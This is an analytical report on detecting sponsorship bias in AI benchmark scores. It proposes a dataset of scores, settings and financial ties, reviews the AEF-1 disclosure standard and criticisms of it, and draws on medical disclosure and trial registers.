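| 0.5 to 1.8 | A bias exists and may be larger than the margin |
| 1.4 to 3.0 | A bias exists and is larger than the margin |

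The margin should reflect how much bias would change a reader's decision. For a ranking, a natural choice is the typical gap between neighbouring models at the top, since a bias of that size could swap them. Artificial Analysis reported leading scores of 60, 56 and 55 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and scores of 53, 53, 51, 50, 48 and 47 on a later version of the index. In October the top three scores were 58, 57 and 55. The nine gaps between neighbours range from 0 to 4 points, with a median of 1, so 1 point is a reasonable margin. A bias of 1 point could explain all of Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra in October.

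This margin applies to the whole index. FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of it, so a bias on that test alone would have to reach about 7 points to move a model's index score by 1 point. For a ranking based on a single benchmark, the margin should be based on the gaps on that benchmark.

The analyst or the evaluator's critics should set the margin before seeing the results, because an evaluator could otherwise choose one wide enough to clear itself. The choice matters for Epoch's seven GPQA Diamond gaps, which average 1.1 points with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.9. We can therefore conclude that developers over-reported by less than 2 points on average in that comparison, but we can't conclude that they over-reported by less than 1.

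If there is no bias, an analyst needs about 137 independent pairs with a standard deviation of 4 points to have an 80% chance of showing that the bias is below 1 point, slightly more than the 125 needed to detect a 1-point bias. When the data are clustered by developer, with eight developers and ρ = 0.3, the smallest margin an analyst could expect to confirm is about 2.3 points, even with an unlimited number of models. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between the leaders.

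## What data would the field need, and what exists now?

Analysts would benefit from better records of existing scores, especially records of who was paying whom when each model was tested. Testing more models from the same few developers would help less, because it would do little to reveal a small bias. Most statistical tests for sponsorship bias need the same few facts about each score, so one dataset could serve nearly all of them.

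### A minimum dataset

The dataset would have one row for each score, with these columns:

| Column | What it holds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the date of the test and whether customers could use that version | Matched pairs; checking that the tested model is the released one |
| Benchmark version | The edition, with any corrected or removed questions | Matched pairs; comparisons over time |
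| Settings | Prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, token limits, scaffold and number of attempts | Separating the effect of the set-up from the rest of a score gap |
| Item-level results | The outcome on each question in each run, and which developers had the question or its answer beforehand | Comparing questions a developer had seen with a holdout set; realistic standard errors |
| Who designed, ran and graded the test | The name of each organisation and of any AI judge | Measuring over-reporting by developers and self-preference by judges |
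| Who paid | Who funded the benchmark and this run of it, and how much | Comparing an evaluator's scores before and after developers start paying |
| Ties | Every tie between these organisations and any developer, with start and end dates | Estimating the tie effect; before-and-after checks; detecting harshness towards rivals |
| Registration | The date of any advance plan, the versions and runs it covered, and the results left unpublished | Detecting selective reporting and the inflation from publishing the best of several versions |

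For example, the row for Epoch AI's result for GPT-5.4 Pro on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would list Epoch as the organisation that ran the test, and OpenAI as both the benchmark's funder and Epoch's customer. The item-level results would mark the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and the 20 that it did not. With similar rows for rival models, anyone could test whether access had helped OpenAI.

Ties are easier to keep in a separate list, with one entry per tie. Software can then match the list to the scores by name and date. For example, a score that Scale AI gave a Meta model in early 2025 would be matched to the entry for Meta as a customer, but not to the entry for its 49% stake, which came later.

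The list has to distinguish "no tie" from "not known", because hidden ties make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose that a share u of the scores recorded as untied actually involve a tie, and that a share w of the scores recorded as tied date from after the tie ended. If every real tie has the effect τ, the analyst will on average find

τ × (1 − u − w).

If the true effect is 4 points and a quarter of each group is misrecorded, the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. It would be even lower if evaluators tended to hide the ties that influenced them most.

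### What *Every Eval Ever* records

The closest thing to this dataset is *Every Eval Ever*, a format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. By June 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each result is a structured text file, and contributors can also attach the outcome on each question. Converters translate results from common testing software and leaderboards into this format.

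In one field, contributors themselves label the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer as "first-party", "third-party" or "collaborative". The labels don't cover funding, so Epoch's FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's models would count as third-party even though OpenAI funded the benchmark.

The project's contributors have also found the label unclear. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the format as of July 2026, a reviewer asks why the field leaves out the evaluator's relationship to the test's creators. Another comment suggests recording the names of the evaluator, the test's creator, the model's creator and the contributor, so that software could work out the relationships. The drawback is that contributors would spell the names differently.

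Republished scores can also carry the wrong source label. The website LLM Stats, for example, mostly collects its scores from developers. If a contributor labels these scores third-party because LLM Stats is not a developer, an analyst could pair a developer's score with a copy of itself and find a gap of zero. A proposed correction, still open in July, would base the label on who produced the score.

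Neither the review summary nor Reuel and colleagues' *Evaluation Cards*, which uses the collection, mentions a field for funding or ownership. The format may not need one if it records names consistently, because an analyst could then add that information from a separate list of financial ties.

### How complete the public record is

Reuel and colleagues checked how much of this information accompanies published scores. They counted 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. The developer and an outsider had both reported scores for 180, or about one in 280. Scores reported only by a developer made up 15.1% of results on tests of agents but 0.8% on safety tests, so over-reporting would be hardest to check where models act on their own.

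The settings are missing even more often than the second score. Reuel and colleagues looked for a few basic settings, such as temperature and the limit on answer length, and found at least one missing for 96.5% of results. Every result on agent tests also lacked the evaluation plan and its limits. The record for a typical benchmark filled in about three of the 28 fields they wanted, and no benchmark linked to a preregistered plan.

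For the 180 combinations with scores from both developers and outsiders, the records include an average of 16.6% of the basic settings for outsiders' scores and 0.0% for developers' scores. An analyst therefore cannot use these records to adjust the gap between the two scores for differences in set-up. Developers may have given some settings in technical reports that the collection missed, since many of its entries come from leaderboards and automatic converters. Researchers could recover those settings by hand.

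By November 2026, the project's live site held 134,652 results, compared with 50,461 in the paper. Reuel and colleagues put the share with an undisclosed setting at 78%. If the site and the paper define a complete result in the same way, about a third of the added results are complete, compared with 3.5% of the original ones. The improvement could come from a few well-documented sources rather than from developers becoming more open.

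About 8% of the results on the site, or nearly 11,000, are first-party. That leaves plenty of developers' scores to check, but few outsiders have run the same tests on the same models. An analyst choosing which to rerun should cover as many developers as possible.

### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

Software can supply scores and settings, but only people and organisations can disclose their ties. The main standard for such disclosure is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum, so it helped write rules that apply to its own work.

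AEF-1 covers more than conflicts of interest. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must at least be able to put their own questions to the model, and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. Dave and colleagues add that the standard deals with payments that depend on the findings and the recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

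Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist restates these rules as questions, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the questions leave large gaps.

Bak-Coleman's first objection is that the checklist covers only current work. It asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the developer last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. He gives an example of each. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. A former OpenAI consultant later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. One member of METR's team was in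 talks with Anthropic about a job while assessing the company.

Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR apparently reported them even though the checklist has no question about them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts could also cover all three cases. But a general duty produces poor data, because when an evaluator mentions no past employment, a reader can't tell whether there was none or whether nobody asked. A specific question about a fixed period would get a comparable yes or no from every evaluator.

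Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 treats a developer's competitors. Evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding in them, but the rule against control covers only the company under evaluation, so Anthropic could in principle control an evaluator that was assessing OpenAI. In his milder, real example, Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. He notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An analyst would still want to know about the investment, because a tie to one developer may make an evaluator harsher on that developer's rivals.

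*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a later open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, partly closes this gap. It says that evaluators working inside AI companies should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies", which would include the host company's competitors. It also rules out "other significant commercial business" with those companies. A minority investment like Anthropic's might still be acceptable, and whether evaluators that sell services to developers meet the conditions would depend on what counts as "significant".

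The remaining objections concern relatives, future access and donors. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who, with his sister, founded an AI company and asked their father to invest in it. The evaluator gives his shares to his sister, takes money from their father's charity and accepts a job from his sister during the evaluation. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

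A better disclosure form could fix the gaps on relatives and donors, but not the one on future access. Nearly every evaluator hopes developers will grant them access again, so nearly all would answer a question about it the same way, and the answers would be useless for comparing them. A record of when each developer granted, refused or withdrew access would be more informative, because analysts could check whether evaluators lost access after harsh reports.

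Bak-Coleman published the post on 3 December 2026, after people involved in the forum responded to his earlier criticism by pointing him to AEF-1. The forum does not appear to have answered the post by 5 December.

### How medicine records ties

Medical journals have shorter disclosure policies and ask about longer periods. Bak-Coleman points out that the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long, compared with 19 pages for AEF-1. The committee's disclosure form covers the past 36 months, and the scientific journal PNAS asks about the past 48. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with the one under discussion. Members of their panels who have such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

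Journals still rely on researchers to report their own ties. In the US, a 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The government publishes each payment in its Open Payments database, with the names of the company and the recipient, the date, the amount and the purpose. The database also lists doctors' ownership stakes. Anyone can check a doctor's statement in a journal article against what companies reported.

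In a similar database for AI, developers would report their payments to evaluators, their investments in evaluators and the value of any free model access they provide. This would be practical because a few companies account for most of the ties. The reports would also reveal ties that evaluators had forgotten or agreed to keep secret, as Epoch agreed to do with OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

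Open Payments has gaps that an AI version could inherit. It does not list job talks or cover many researchers without a medical qualification. A donation that reached an evaluator through a charity would also be missing unless the charity had to report it. Some conflicts do not involve money. Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

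### A register of evaluations

A list of ties can't reveal unpublished scores. Medicine addresses this problem with trial registers. The best known is the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, where each entry lists the sponsor, the treatments, the planned number of patients and the main outcome. The site keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether the sponsor later changed the outcome. Trials that stop early or never start stay on the register, labelled as such.

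At least one protocol, PREP-Eval, has been proposed for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues cite it as a manuscript under review in 2025. For plans and pilot runs, their own framework provides only a field for linking to separate registers.

To be useful for detecting sponsorship bias, a register would have to record two sets of facts. Before the first run, the evaluator or developer would enter:

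- the model versions, including private variants, and the benchmark version
- the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing which score to report
- the rival models in any comparison
- who is paying, and who can delay or prevent publication.

Afterwards, it would record every run in the register and state whether it had published, withheld, corrected or withdrawn the score. The register should keep the old score after a correction. For example, when OpenAI revised the metrics for its Astra model, a register would have shown the old and new figures and the reason for each change.

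A register can help readers even if some results remain secret. Suppose a developer registers comparisons with a rival on 20 benchmarks and publishes 15, on which its model leads by an average of 4 points. If each unpublished lead lies somewhere between −10 and +10 points, the average over all 20 benchmarks must lie between

(15 × 4 − 5 × 10) ÷ 20 = 0.5 points

and

(15 × 4 + 5 × 10) ÷ 20 = 5.5 points.

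Without the register, readers would not know that five comparisons were missing and would have no reason to doubt the 4 points.

Developers may not want to reveal that an unreleased model exists. The register could accept a sealed entry, publish only its date, and open it when the model comes out. If the developer abandons the model, the register could open the entry after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

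A register of benchmark runs would be harder to enforce than one of drug trials. A drug trial is difficult to hide because it needs patients, hospitals and regulators' permission. A developer can run a public benchmark on its own computers in an afternoon, see the result, and then register the run as if it were still planned. Developers also run so many tests while training a model that registering them all would be impractical. It would make sense to start with evaluators that keep their questions private or collect votes, because developers can't get a score without them. Arena could register every private model variant it tests, and Epoch could register every run on its withheld problems. For public benchmarks, a register would mostly depend on developers' honesty.

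Registered studies also have to be published, and in medicine they often are not. Medical journals can at least refuse unregistered trials. The closest equivalent in AI would be for leaderboards to list only registered scores or clearly mark unregistered ones. A new body could also run the register. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse could make registration a condition of both.

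### Confidential evidence and secret questions

Developers object that detailed records would expose their secrets, and this is a real problem for the deepest evaluations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

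METR negotiated the right to say whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures do not let readers check the conclusions, but a dataset could record whether a developer had the right to redact and how much it used that right. Analysts could then test whether evaluators reach milder conclusions when developers have it.

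Most of the minimum dataset is less sensitive than METR's evidence. Payment dates and temperature settings would not help a competitor build a better model. Exact payments might reveal a company's plans or an evaluator's prices, but broad bands such as "$100,000 to $1 million" would be enough for many tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that agreements between developers and evaluators could include secrecy terms and rules for a third party to hold evaluators' notes in escrow. It warns that giving the developer too much control over notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility.

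Evaluators also need to protect their private test questions, which a developer may be able to see if they are run through its own service. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this risk gets too little attention, and that readers cannot fully trust evaluators who lack privacy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with MLCommons' AILuminate in which, according to Google DeepMind's William Isaac and two co-authors, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

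Evaluators can publish item-level results without publishing the questions. The dataset can identify each question by a code and show which models answered it correctly and which developers had seen it. For Tier 4 of FrontierMath, that would be 48 rows for each model.

Even the coded results can stay private if the analyst sends software to the data. AIMS, a research group at Stanford University, used this approach in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*. Participants submitted code to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the group ran it on recorded answers that it had never released. An evaluator could similarly run an outside analyst's test for sponsorship bias and return only the estimate and its margin of error. Someone without a stake in the result would have to confirm that the evaluator had used the complete data.

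Keeping test questions private has drawbacks. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, private holdout sets brought benchmark scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further apart on a few. The companies and customers were simulated, so the result shows what could happen but not how often. Outsiders also can't inspect private questions for topics that favour a sponsor, which is another reason to record who chose them.

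### Small evaluators and the loss of access

Keeping records takes time that small evaluators may not have. Testing software can save the settings and item-level results automatically, so most of the extra work is documenting ties. A one-page form for these ties, updated once a year and linked to every score, would be less work than a long checklist for each evaluation.

Disclosure could also make poor evaluators look worse than rich ones. Adan and colleagues studied 12 evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators often designed tests but depended on others for computing power, funding or access to models. An evaluator that needs free credits from a developer would have a tie to declare, while one with a large charitable grant might have none, even if the donor's fortune came from AI shares. Adan and colleagues code a grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers,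 and a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Analysts should record grants and credits as separate kinds of tie, and include donors' holdings where possible.

Their study also shows why the dataset needs separate entries for who designed a test and who ran it. In a joint exercise by government AI institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. A single column for "the evaluator" would hide who made which choices.

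The most serious objection to disclosure is that developers might respond by ending access. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who depend on industry for computing and models feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings, even without explicit censorship. If developers dropped the evaluators who gave them low scores, the dataset would gradually fill with favourable results, much as the medical literature did when companies left failed trials unpublished. The average effect of ties to developers would then partly reflect which evaluators had kept their access.

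Developers have the most power over tests that take place before release or need access to internal systems. They have less over tests of released models, which outsiders can usually reach as ordinary customers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that legislators require companies to fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the outcome. That would make it harder to punish a critical evaluator. It would also help analysts by ruling out the possibility that developers picked evaluators who already liked their models, as random assignment of auditors did for Gujarat's factories.

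### What could be collected now

An analyst could begin the list of ties today, using company announcements, evaluators' funding pages and news reports. Some entries would look like this:

| Evaluator | Developer | Tie | Start | Detail still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta | Customer | 2019 | Spending in each year |
| Scale AI | Meta | 49% stake | 2025 | Any smaller stake before the deal, and any later change |
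| Epoch AI | OpenAI | Funding of FrontierMath | 2024 or earlier | Amount and date of the contract |
| Common Sense Media | OpenAI | Partnership | January 2024 | Amount, and an end date if it has ended |
| Common Sense Media | Anthropic | Funding of its institute | By May 2026 | Amount and date of the first payment |
| Goodfire | Anthropic | Shareholding | April 2025 | Size of the stake, and whether Anthropic still holds it |

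Acknowledgements in research papers are another source. The *Evaluation Cards* paper, for instance, states that one of its senior researchers receives part of his support from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Staff biographies give past employers, often with dates. Company filings and investment announcements reveal some shareholdings, though they rarely show when a private investor has sold its shares.

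Many scores are also available. *Every Eval Ever* supplies them in a common format, and AIMS has released a public dataset of answers to individual questions. Benchmarks' release notes usually describe corrected questions. Baack and colleagues have recorded which benchmarks developers highlighted in 2025. An analyst could find some of the missing settings in technical reports or ask the developers for them.

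Other information will stay unknown unless someone discloses it, including most payments, the value of free model access, job talks, private runs and contract terms. Public sources are also more likely to report large deals than small ones, so a first version of the list would show Meta's $15 billion investment but miss a $20,000 consulting fee.

The work is manageable if the analyst starts with the evaluators. The results in Reuel and colleagues' audit came from 30 organisations, so checking each against 20 developers would mean examining 600 relationships. Each tie found would apply to all the scores the organisation gave that developer's models while the tie lasted. Two people should code the ties independently and without seeing the scores, because someone who already suspects an evaluator of favouritism may search harder for its ties.
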